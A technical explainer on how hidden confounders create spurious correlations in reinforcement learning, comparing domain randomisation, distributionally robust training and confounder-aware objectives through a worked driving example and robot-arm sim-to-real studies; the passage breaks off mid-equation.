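# Robustness to confounded correlations in reinforcement learning, compared with domain randomisation and distributionally robust training

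## How hidden causes mislead a policy, and three ways to prepare for change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers use it for robots, games, traffic signals and self-driving cars. The agent usually learns in one setting, often a simulator, and then works in another, where its performance can drop sharply. One cause is a correlation that held during training only because of a hidden factor. When that factor changes, the correlation can disappear, and decisions based on it go wrong.

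*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car. Traffic is heavy by day and light at night because people go home, not because it is dark. A car that has only driven on such roads can learn to treat a dark sky as a sign of an empty street, which leaves it badly prepared for traffic from an evening concert.

Researchers prepare agents for such changes in roughly three ways. Domain randomisation trains the agent on many varied environments and maximises its average result. Distributionally robust training fixes a set of possible environments and maximises the result in the worst of them. Confounder-aware methods model the hidden factor, or at least its effects. These methods overlap considerably, so comparing what varies during training and who chooses the variation is more useful than treating them as competing approaches.

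### Policies, returns and causes

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, a distribution over starting states, and a transition model $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to know about the past. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the quality of a policy is its expected return:

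$$J(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The nominal environment, with transition model $P^0$, is the one in which training takes place.

A transition model gives the frequencies of next states, but it doesn't represent why two features of the next state tend to occur together, or how they would change if one of their causes did. That requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that each compute one variable from its direct causes and some random noise. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the idea with scurvy. Eating fruit determines a sailor's vitamin C level, which, together with chance, determines whether the sailor falls ill.

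An intervention sets a variable from outside. If the captain orders everyone to eat fruit, a constant replaces the equation that determined fruit-eating, and the other equations stay the same. $P(Y \mid do(X=x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ after such an order, while $P(Y \mid X=x)$ is its distribution among cases in which $X$ happened to equal $x$. The two can differ if, for example, the sailors who choose to eat fruit are officers, who also sleep in dry bunks. Rank is then a confounder, a variable that causes two others and so makes them correlated. A correlation between two variables is spurious when neither causes the other, and it lasts only as long as their common cause works as before.

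### Where the hidden cause sits

In the driving example, the confounder is the daily rhythm of sun and human activity, which affects two parts of the state, brightness and traffic. The agent sees these effects but not their cause. Ding and colleagues model this as a state-confounded decision process, in which each part of the next state depends on the current state, the action and a hidden variable $c_t$. Neither the reward nor the agent's action depends directly on $c_t$.

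A confounder can also sit between an action and its outcome, when the agent learns from records of somebody else's decisions. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a doctor who prescribes aggressive treatment precisely when a patient seems to have a severe underlying condition, for reasons that never reach the file. Write $u$ for the hidden severity. The average reward in the records and the average reward under an intervention are

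$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s).$$

The difference in weights alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose half of all patients are severe cases, and the doctor treats 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Severe patients recover 40% of the time with treatment and 20% without, while mild patients recover 90% of the time with treatment and 80% without. Treatment helps both groups, but 90% of treated patients are severe cases, so the records show 45% of treated patients recovering ($0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.9$) against 74% of untreated patients. Overall, 65% would recover if everyone were treated and 50% if no one were. An agent that compares the recorded recovery rates directly will withhold a treatment that works. More records of the same kind would make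 its estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

This problem goes away when the agent acts in the environment itself, because it then chooses actions based on what it observes, plus perhaps a random draw. The hidden severity can affect the choice only through the visible state, so $P(u \mid s,a)$ equals $P(u \mid s)$ and the two formulas give the same result.

State confounding remains even when the agent chooses its own actions. The car can steer and brake, but it can't put rush-hour traffic on a midnight road. Breaking the correlation between brightness and traffic would require intervening on one of them, and the car's actions affect neither. Ding and colleagues make this point against the common assumption that an agent free to experiment has no confounding problem. Deng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a recommendation system. If the items users click on in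 training nearly always have clickbait wording, the system may learn to recommend clickbait, even though it chose every recommendation itself.

An agent's own habits can also produce correlations without an outside cause, an effect known as policy confounding. *Bad Habits* (2023) reports that agents in deterministic environments can choose actions from information that merely tracks their progress through an episode. For example, a robot that always takes the same route can infer its location from the elapsed time. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes the resulting shortcuts as effective only along the paths that the agent usually follows. So an agent that learns from its own actions avoids the bias caused by another decision-maker's hidden knowledge, but its habits can introduce a different bias.

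The remaining place for a confounder is a hidden context, which stays fixed for a whole episode, affects everything in it, and has a different distribution at deployment. For example, a wet road darkens the asphalt and lengthens the braking distance, and a patient's metabolism affects both today's blood test and next week's response to a drug. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) models this as a contextual decision process, in which the state consists of a context that stays constant during the episode and a remainder that changes. An agent that cannot see the context has to guess it from its observations, and it learns to guess from how often each context occurred in training. If one road in a hundred was icy in training and one in three is icy at deployment, the agent will underestimate the chance of ice. Experimenting helps the agent find out which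 context it is in, but does not change the mix of contexts it will meet later.

The three positions overlap. In the doctor's records, the severity of the patient's illness confounds action and outcome, but it may well also be a context that persists throughout treatment. Ding and colleagues distinguish their model from the contextual one mainly by timing, since their confounder can take a new value at every step.

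### When a spurious correlation does harm

A change in a correlation often need not harm a policy trained on correlated data, because a policy that is already optimal in every state stays optimal however often each state occurs. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a classical theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that in any finite Markov decision process, a single policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Such a policy acts optimally on dark roads whether they are empty or crowded. If crowded nights become more common, its average return may fall because crowded roads are slower, but no other policy would do better.

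For the correlation to cause mistakes, some part of that ideal has to fail. The plainest way is missing information. Suppose the agent makes a single decision on the basis of an observation $o$, and the reward also depends on something hidden, $h$. The best it can do is to choose the action that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid o)\, r(o,h,a).$$

Here the correct solution uses the correlation between $o$ and $h$. A driver who cannot see round the bend is right to use the hour as evidence about the traffic there. When the hidden cause changes, $P(h \mid o)$ also changes, and the action that was best in training can become a poor one.

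Information can be effectively missing even when an agent can observe it. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right enclosure. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training produces a policy that relies on maps. But it may have seen too few maps to read new ones reliably, and if it succeeds in fewer than 95% of new zoos, peeking would have been the better policy. This failure can occur without a shift in the distribution of zoos, though a shift would be expected to make it more common.

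Ideal policies also presuppose good data on every state, and correlated training starves some states of data. A car that sees both the sky and the traffic has all the information it needs at night. What it lacks is practice on crowded nights. With unlimited practice and a model flexible enough to represent the truth, that would sort itself out. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, work out what happens otherwise, for the kind of curve-fitting that many algorithms use to estimate future return. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often an input occurs at deployment and how often it occurred in training, let $n$ be the number of training examples, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error of the best available model at any single input. Up to constants, the squared error of ordinary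 least squares at deployment is at most

$$C\varepsilon^2 + C\,\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The second term shrinks as data accumulate. The first does not, and Amortila and colleagues construct cases in which the error comes as close as one likes to $C\varepsilon^2$ even with infinite data.

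Least squares can select a model that is perfect on common inputs and bad on rare ones, because rare inputs contribute little to the training error. Suppose a combination of features makes up 1% of training states and 30% of deployment states, so the ratio $C$ is 30. Suppose also that outcomes range from $-1$ to $1$ and the best available model is never off by more than $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The model that least squares selects can still have a typical error of about 0.27 in deployment. Amortila and colleagues also give a different fitting procedure, which compares candidate models only on inputs where they clearly disagree. Its error with unlimited data no longer grows with $C$, and it uses no causal knowledge. But if a combination never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and these guarantees no longer apply.

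Changed dynamics are the remaining route to harm, and the one that the formal models of state confounding emphasise. If a confounder $c$ takes a fresh value from a distribution $q$ at every step, the transition model that the agent experiences is an average:

$$P_q(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_c q(c)\, P(s' \mid s,a,c).$$

When $q$ changes, the transition model changes too, so the same action in the same fully visible state leads to different next states. The old policy was optimal for the previous decision process. Neither flexible models nor perfect coverage of the nominal environment protects against this.

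### Three objectives in one notation

The three ways of preparing for change all start from the expected return $J(\pi,P)$ and differ in what they do with $P$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{domain randomisation:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big] \\[4pt]
\text{distributionally robust training:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P) \\[4pt]
\text{robustness to the confounder:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \min_{q\in\mathcal{D}} J(\pi,P_q)
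\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, $\xi$ is a list of simulator parameters, $P_\xi$ is the transition model they produce, and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the designer draws them, usually afresh for each episode. The parameters may be physical, such as mass and friction, or visual, such as textures, lighting and camera position. Visual parameters change what the agent observes, and $P_\xi$ can be read as covering that too. Domain randomisation deliberately creates hidden contexts, because, as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out, drawing $\xi$ at the start of each episode without showing it to the agent creates a decision process with a latent part.

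The choice of $\rho$ matters a great deal because an environment with 1% of the probability gets 1% of the weight, however badly the policy does there. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that domain randomisation helps within or near the variations included in training, with no guarantee beyond them. It also warns that very broad randomisation can make a robot overcautious even under normal conditions. Ding and colleagues liken domain randomisation to a randomised controlled trial. The comparison holds if the designer draws brightness and traffic independently, since this intervenes on the simulator so that their common cause no longer affects either. If the designer randomises tyre friction but not the traffic schedule, every environment keeps the same spurious correlation between brightness and traffic.

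In the second line, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) interprets as all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with some historical data. The minimum represents an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then picks the model in $\mathcal{U}$ on which it performs worst. Designers commonly define $\mathcal{U}$ as a ball containing every model within some distance $\sigma$ of the nominal $P^0$. They also usually let the opponent choose separately for every state and action, which makes the set "rectangular" and, as *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, keeps the problem tractable.

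In the third line, $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of possible distributions for the confounder, and $P_q$ is the averaged transition model from above. The opponent can change only how often each value of $c$ occurs. This is the second objective with the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U} = \{P_q : q \in \mathcal{D}\}$.

The substitution greatly changes the size and shape of the set. A transition model for a process with 100 states and 4 actions has $100 \times 4 \times 99 = 39{,}600$ free numbers, and a ball around $P^0$ allows small changes in all of them. If the confounder has two values and a distribution that stays fixed over time, the structured set has one free number, the probability that $c = 1$, so it is a line segment in that 39,600-dimensional space. A small ball does not reach the far end of the segment, and a ball large enough to reach it also includes a vast number of models that no behaviour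 of the confounder could produce. The policy is then trained to be robust to those models as well. Ding and colleagues describe this as a choice between too little robustness and too much caution.

Using the smaller set requires someone to supply or estimate $P(s' \mid s,a,c)$ for a variable $c$ that the agent never sees. Action confounding makes this harder, because the records do not determine even the nominal model. One can then use partial identification, which derives upper and lower limits on quantities the data do not determine. Causal Bellman bounds do this for the value of a policy.

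When the confounder is a context that stays fixed for an episode, the third objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_c q(c)\, J(\pi,P_c),$$

and the uncertainty set contains distributions over environments instead of single transition models. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds exactly one distribution, the minimum has nothing to choose from and the formula is domain randomisation over $c$. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds every distribution, the opponent puts all the probability on the single worst context. Everything in between is a decision about how far the mix of hidden causes might drift.

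## One small driving problem solved by each method

A constructed example with a single decision shows where the three objectives lead to different policies. Brightness and traffic come from Ding and colleagues, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

Traffic is heavy or light with equal chance. The car drives slowly or fast, and earns a reward of 1 if its speed suits the traffic (slow when heavy, fast when light) and 0 if not. It cannot observe the traffic directly, but it observes brightness. In training, roads are bright when traffic is heavy and dark when it is light 95% of the time. The pattern reverses on the other 5%, such as concert nights and public holidays. The car also has a traffic sensor, which is right 80% of the time. Given the traffic, the sensor's errors are independent of brightness.

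Following brightness earns 0.95 on average, and following the sensor earns 0.80. Using both cues earns no more than following brightness alone. The cues disagree in 23% of episodes, and brightness is right in most of these (19% of all episodes), so the best policy ignores the sensor. A more cautious rule, slowing down whenever either cue indicates heavy traffic, earns 0.875.

If the hidden daily rhythm changed so that brightness agreed with traffic only half the time, following brightness would earn 0.50, while following the sensor would still earn 0.80. A method prepares the car for that change if it trains the car to follow the sensor.

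### Randomising the right thing, often enough

Varying friction or road texture doesn't change the correlation, so a policy that follows brightness earns 0.95 in every resulting environment.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for prediction from several training environments, using a linear model with Gaussian variables. Their separation parameter $\gamma$ measures how much the average values of the spurious features, given the stable ones, differ between environments. When $\gamma = 0$, the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. A few environments that differ in this way can therefore be more informative than many that do not.

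Now suppose that in a share $\alpha$ of episodes the simulator picks brightness by a coin toss, independently of traffic. In those episodes brightness agrees with traffic half the time, so its average agreement is

$$0.95(1-\alpha) + 0.50\,\alpha = 0.95 - 0.45\,\alpha.$$

The car cannot tell from a single decision which kind of episode it is in, so it follows whichever cue is better on average. The sensor is better only if $0.95 - 0.45\alpha < 0.80$, which means $\alpha > 1/3$. With 30% of episodes randomised, following brightness still earns 0.815, so the optimal policy is the same as with no randomisation. A handful of episodes that separate the two cues, as in the mazes discussed later, does not change the optimal policy either. If the designer reverses the pattern in the altered episodes, so that brightness agrees with traffic only 5% of the time, the sensor becomes the better cue once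 just over one sixth of all episodes are altered.

Since lighting is a common thing to randomise, a designer might break this correlation without meaning to. But this works only if the lighting varies independently of traffic. Making every scene slightly brighter or darker isn't enough, because days stay brighter than nights. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) lists sensor noise among the parameters a designer can vary, but randomising it makes the problem worse here. If the noise lowers the sensor's average accuracy to 0.70, the threshold for $\alpha$ rises to $(0.95-0.70)/0.45$, or about 56%.

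A well-known image task has the same structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to predict a label that matched the digit's shape 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Colour was therefore a better predictor than shape in training, with an average agreement of 85%, and ordinary training on both environments produced a model that relied on it. Its accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. The paper's alternative penalises a model if the best way to use its features differs between environments, and it reached 66.9% in the test. This method uses the difference between 80% and 90%, which averaging discards, but it requires a record of which environment each image came from.

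### An opponent that can change anything

For distributionally robust training, we let the uncertainty set contain every joint distribution of traffic, brightness and sensor reading within total-variation distance $\sigma$ of the training distribution. Total-variation distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, so the opponent can move up to $\sigma$ of probability from any combination of values to any other.

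If the car follows brightness, the opponent moves probability from cases where brightness is right to cases where it is wrong, and the expected reward falls to $0.95 - \sigma$. If the car follows the sensor, the opponent does the same for the sensor, and the expected reward falls to $0.80 - \sigma$. Following brightness therefore stays 0.15 ahead until the sensor policy's expected reward reaches zero at $\sigma = 0.80$.

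*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the general formula for small total-variation balls. In the notation used here, the worst case lowers the average by $\sigma$ times the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes. Both policies have outcomes of 0 and 1, so both lose exactly $\sigma$. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) similarly describes the worst distribution for larger balls as one that moves probability onto the worst outcome.

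A car that chooses its speed by tossing a coin has an expected reward of 0.5 in every case, so the opponent cannot lower it. Once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.45, the coin toss beats following brightness, and the robust policy ignores both cues.

Following the sensor is not the best policy at any radius. For $\sigma$ up to 0.45, the opponent can spread its changes over the four combinations of cues so that brightness remains at least as good a guide as the sensor in each. No policy can then earn more than $0.95-\sigma$. Above 0.45, the opponent can make every combination of cues uninformative, and no policy earns more than 0.5.

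Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a more general version for classifiers scored as right or wrong. Over a broad family of divergence balls, the classifier with the lower training error also has the lower worst-case error, until the worst case reaches 100% error. They attribute this to the opponent being able to reweight every data point separately. The argument depends on the scoring. If a crash were penalised far more heavily than a delay, policies could differ in their worst outcomes, and the ball might then change their ranking.

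### An opponent that can change only the correlation

Suppose instead that the opponent can change only how often brightness and traffic follow their usual pattern (their agreement rate). In the worst case, following brightness earns a reward equal to the lowest agreement rate the set allows, while following the sensor earns 0.80 whatever the rate. The sensor policy therefore has the higher worst-case reward whenever the set allows a rate below 0.80.

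Lowering the agreement by $\sigma$ moves the joint distribution by a total-variation distance of exactly $\sigma$, so the two kinds of set can be compared at the same radius:

| Radius $\sigma$ | Follow brightness, either set | Follow sensor, unstructured set | Follow sensor, structured set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

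The structured opponent harms the brightness policy as much as the unstructured opponent does. The sensor policy performs best from $\sigma = 0.15$ onwards because the designer has ruled out damage to the sensor.

One can reach the same policy without choosing a radius, by dividing the training episodes into groups and maximising the score in the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) do this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with groups defined by a spurious attribute and the correct label. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups, so the worst case is always a single group. Here the groups are the four combinations of brightness and traffic. Following brightness scores 1 on bright, busy roads and dark, empty ones, but 0 on dark, busy roads and bright, empty ones, so its worst-group score is 0. Following the sensor scores 0.80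 in all four groups.

This requires a record of brightness and the true traffic for every training episode, though not at deployment. In the example, the traffic labels can be inferred from the rewards, since a slow car that earns 1 must have been in heavy traffic, but few real tasks allow this. Using the sensor reading instead of the true traffic would reverse the result. When the two cues disagree, brightness is right 83% of the time (0.19 out of 0.23), so the worst-group score would be 0.83 for following brightness and 0.17 for following the sensor.

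Even small labelling errors matter, because the informative groups are small. Dark, busy roads make up 2.5% of training episodes and dark, empty ones 47.5%. If 5% of the traffic labels are wrong, half of the episodes labelled dark and busy actually have empty roads. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) points out that a standard image benchmark for spurious correlations already contains mislabelled examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that group labels are rarely available in practice, and that an automatic tool for finding the groups performed poorly when they were very unequal in size.

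Large neural networks can memorise the rare cases, a difficulty that the driving example leaves out. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender. Ordinary training and worst-group training both fitted every group in the training data almost perfectly, and both scored 41.1% on the worst test group. A strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation, and the worst-group score was then 86.7% with worst-group training and 37.8% with ordinary training.

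### When the sensor fails instead

The structured policy depends on a judgement about which cue will remain reliable. Suppose the sensor degrades until it is right only half the time, while brightness still agrees with traffic 95% of the time. The structured policy then earns 0.50, and the shortcut policy earns 0.95. The structured set did not include this change, so the policy's guarantee of 0.80 does not apply.

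Neither cue causes the traffic. The sensor reading is an effect of traffic, and brightness and traffic share a hidden cause. A rule that admitted only causes of traffic would therefore leave the car with no cues. The choice between the cues depends on which one's relationship to traffic will stay the same, and so on whether the sensor is more likely to change than the city's habits. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, where they note that symptoms can reliably predict an illness without causing it.

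Evidence suggests that designers often misjudge which relationships are stable. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to features chosen as likely causes. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the data sets where the gap was largest. The relationship to the outcome had changed considerably for many of the features labelled causal, but hardly at all for many of the others. This resembles the broken-sensor case, although hidden confounders or mistaken labels could also explain it.

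Good test results do not show that shortcuts are generally safe. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation, so ordinary training looks good on them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, add that a good average in new conditions can hide subsets on which the shortcut fails. Experiments can also favour methods that avoid shortcuts. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues found that a policy restricted to causal features performed almost as well as before when the spurious features were replaced with noise at test time, but this changed only features that the policy had already excluded.

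Even when the designer is right about the sensor, following it loses 0.15 per episode as long as nothing shifts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly finds that learning a spurious correlation can reduce test error while the correlation holds. Hu and colleagues measured the trade-off on real data, using an opponent that could change only the mix of classes. On the Adult data set, the structured method cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On the satimage data set, it raised the ordinary error by seven percentage points and did not improve the worst case.

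Whether it is worth giving up 0.15 depends on how likely the change is. If brightness becomes uninformative with probability $p$, following it earns $0.95 - 0.45p$ on average, so the sensor is better only when $p$ exceeds one third. This is the same calculation as for domain randomisation, with $p$ in place of $\alpha$. Randomising brightness in half the episodes therefore amounts to training for a world in which the correlation has an even chance of vanishing.

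A designer who does not know which cue will fail can include both possibilities in the uncertainty set. If either cue may drop to 50% accuracy, but not both at once, the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward randomly follows brightness 40% of the time and the sensor 60%. Its expected reward is 0.68 if either cue fails and 0.86 if neither does.

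## A robot arm trained on randomised images

In the driving example, the designer could know that brightness was the unreliable cue, but engineers who train robots in simulation usually have to guess which features of the simulator are wrong. They use simulation because real hardware is slow and easily damaged, but the robot then encounters colours, friction and delays that differ from the simulated ones. Domain randomisation varies many of these features at once, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation.

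### Random textures and random physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. This was supervised learning, but researchers later applied the same method to reinforcement learning. For each training image, the simulator randomised the lighting and the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, moved the camera slightly, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The textures were unrealistic flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using its estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

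The simulator coloured every object at random, so the network could not use colour to identify the target and had to rely on shape and size. When Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of training, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. On tidy tables it rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, so a test without clutter would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers deliberately kept the table's height fixed, which reduced the task to two dimensions. But at a fixed height, an object's position in the image largely determines its distance from the camera. A network can learn that relation as if it always held, and it will then misjudge distances on a taller table.

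Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomised the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target position, and the simulator varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter of its default value to four times that value), the puck's friction and the delay between actions. Slightly simplified, the training loop runs as follows:

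1. Draw a target position and a set of physical parameters $\xi$, each from its own range, and keep them for the whole episode. (Sensor noise and the exact delay also vary from step to step.)
2. Run the current policy for 100 steps, about four seconds, without showing it $\xi$.
3. Give a reward of 0 for each step on which the puck is at the target and $-1$ for every other step, and store the episode together with $\xi$.
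4. Take a batch of stored episodes. With probability 0.8, replace an episode's target with a place the puck actually reached, so that failed attempts also supply examples of success.
5. Update a second network, the critic, which predicts future return from the state, the action, the target and $\xi$. Then adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates more highly.
6. Return to the first step. Peng and colleagues repeated the update about 8,000 times, using some 100 million simulated steps.

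The critic can use $\xi$ because it is needed only during training, when the simulator provides its value. The policy has to work on the real robot without $\xi$, so Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past states and actions from one step to the next. If the puck slides further than expected after the first push, the policy can infer that friction is low and push more gently.

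| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The trials are few, but the difference between 0% and the randomised policies' results is hard to attribute to chance. When friction is a hidden context, a policy without memory needs one way of pushing that works tolerably across the whole range of frictions, weighted by how often each occurred in training. A policy with memory depends on those frequencies mainly at the start of an episode, before the puck has moved.

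### Ranges that adjust themselves

Setting 95 ranges by hand is laborious, and wider ranges are not always better. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a wider distribution covers larger simulator errors but makes the task harder to learn.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the choice of ranges. Training starts in a single environment, calibrated to the real robot. From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to the lower or upper end of its current range, draws the other parameters as usual and counts the policy's successes. Once it has enough counts for that end of the range, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the algorithm moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below the lower threshold, it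 moves that end back in. The ranges therefore widen as the policy improves. The network had memory, and the researchers hoped it would learn to adapt to new environments during use once the training environments became too varied for it to memorise a solution to each.

At every stage the algorithm draws the parameters from a product of separate uniform distributions,

$$P(\xi) = \prod_i U(\phi_i^{L}, \phi_i^{H}),$$

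where $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the current ends of the range for parameter $i$. Two parameters in the list therefore never become correlated, however wide their ranges grow. But the rule for widening takes no account of shortcuts. A policy that depends on a parameter staying near its usual value will do badly at the ends of that range, and the range will stop growing until further training removes the dependence. So the parameter that most needs variation may get the least of it for a long time.

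Some newer methods no longer draw each parameter independently. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a heating and cooling controller on simulated rooms with 25 parameters. It draws them from a learned joint distribution, represented by a normalizing flow (a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one). This favours realistic combinations of parameters, but it can also preserve a correlation between two parameters throughout training, which the policy can then exploit. The basic method is also used outside physical control. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies it to software agents by randomising text noise, tool errors and irrelevant tools.

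### Randomisation as intervention

None of this explains why unrealistic textures should help with real tables. Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, give a causal explanation. They assume a hidden state $s$, such as the positions of the arm and the target, that determines rewards and, together with the actions, the next state. The robot sees only an image

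$$x = q_d(s),$$

where $q_d$ is the rendering map of environment $d$. Two environments can share the same physics and the same task but have different rendering maps, because one has a blue table and the other a striped one.

A designer can intervene on the rendering map by changing camera angles, colours or textures, which usually requires access to the simulator's graphics engine. The designer can also alter the finished image, for example by cropping, flipping or shifting it. These changes, known as data augmentation, need no simulator but are easier to get wrong. If the task is to reach a red target and the augmentation changes colours throughout the image, the target may no longer be red, in which case the reward no longer matches the image.

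Choosing the table's colour at random is an intervention, like the captain's order to eat fruit. On this view, the colours can be as unrealistic as the designer likes, and they only need to vary during training if they will differ in reality.

Mozifian and colleagues support this with a theorem adapted from work by Jonas Peters and colleagues on causal discovery. Suppose the state consists of the variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and the reward depends on them linearly, with Gaussian noise. If the training environments include an intervention on every $X_i$, the direct causes of the reward are identifiable, meaning that enough data will single them out.

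A two-variable example shows why every variable needs an intervention. Let $X_1$ be the arm's progress towards the target and $X_2$ the hue of the table. The reward is $X_1$ plus noise. A hidden variable $C$, perhaps the template from which the designer built the scene, raises both:

$$X_1 = C + \eta_1, \qquad X_2 = C + \eta_2, \qquad R = X_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $C$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The method of Peters and colleagues looks for sets of variables whose relationship to the reward is the same in every environment, and keeps the variables that all such sets have in common. In the original environment, the best line for predicting reward from hue has slope $1/2$. In a second environment, where the simulator picks the hue at random, the slope is 0, so hue alone fails the test. Progress alone passes, with slope 1 in both environments. Progress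 and hue together also pass, because hue adds nothing once progress is known.

But the empty set also passes, because the rewards have the same distribution in both environments. It shares no variable with the other sets, so the method identifies no cause. A third environment that intervenes on the arm's progress, for example by spreading its starting positions more widely, changes the distribution of rewards and eliminates the empty set. The remaining sets share only $X_1$, the true cause.

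The theorem does not cover the experiments that Mozifian and colleagues then ran. Their robots received images instead of a list of variables, their networks were not linear, and the researchers randomised the background and the table but not every part of the state. The theorem also assumes that the listed variables make up the whole state, which rules out a hidden variable that affects the reward directly. However, a policy that only has to ignore the hue does not need the causes of reward to be identifiable, because randomising the hue in the example already makes it useless as a predictor.

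Mozifian and colleagues call an intervention valid if it improves generalisation. A second theorem states that any intervention is valid if the resulting decision process is bisimilar to the original. Two states are bisimilar if each action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Repainting the table preserves bisimilarity, but moving the target does not.

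Taken literally, the theorem is too strong. A simulator that renders every scene in total darkness leaves the rewards and dynamics of the hidden state unchanged, but the robot learns nothing from the images. Mozifian and colleagues warn that varying irrelevant factors, or varying the right ones too much, can make transfer worse. The theorem is more useful as a warning that a change to the rewards or dynamics may also change what the robot should do. Peng and colleagues make such a change when they vary friction. A robot should ignore the colour of the table but adapt to the friction of the puck, so the case for invariance applies to randomised images but not to randomised physics.

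### Penalties for noticing the background

Randomised images make the background useless as a cue, but a network trained on a limited number of them may still memorise the backgrounds it has seen. Mozifian and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the network to represent equivalent scenes in the same way. An encoder turns each image into a vector $z$, and training reduces

$$\Big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert_1 - |\hat R(z_i) - \hat R(z_j)| - \gamma\, W_2(\hat P_i, \hat P_j)\Big)^2$$

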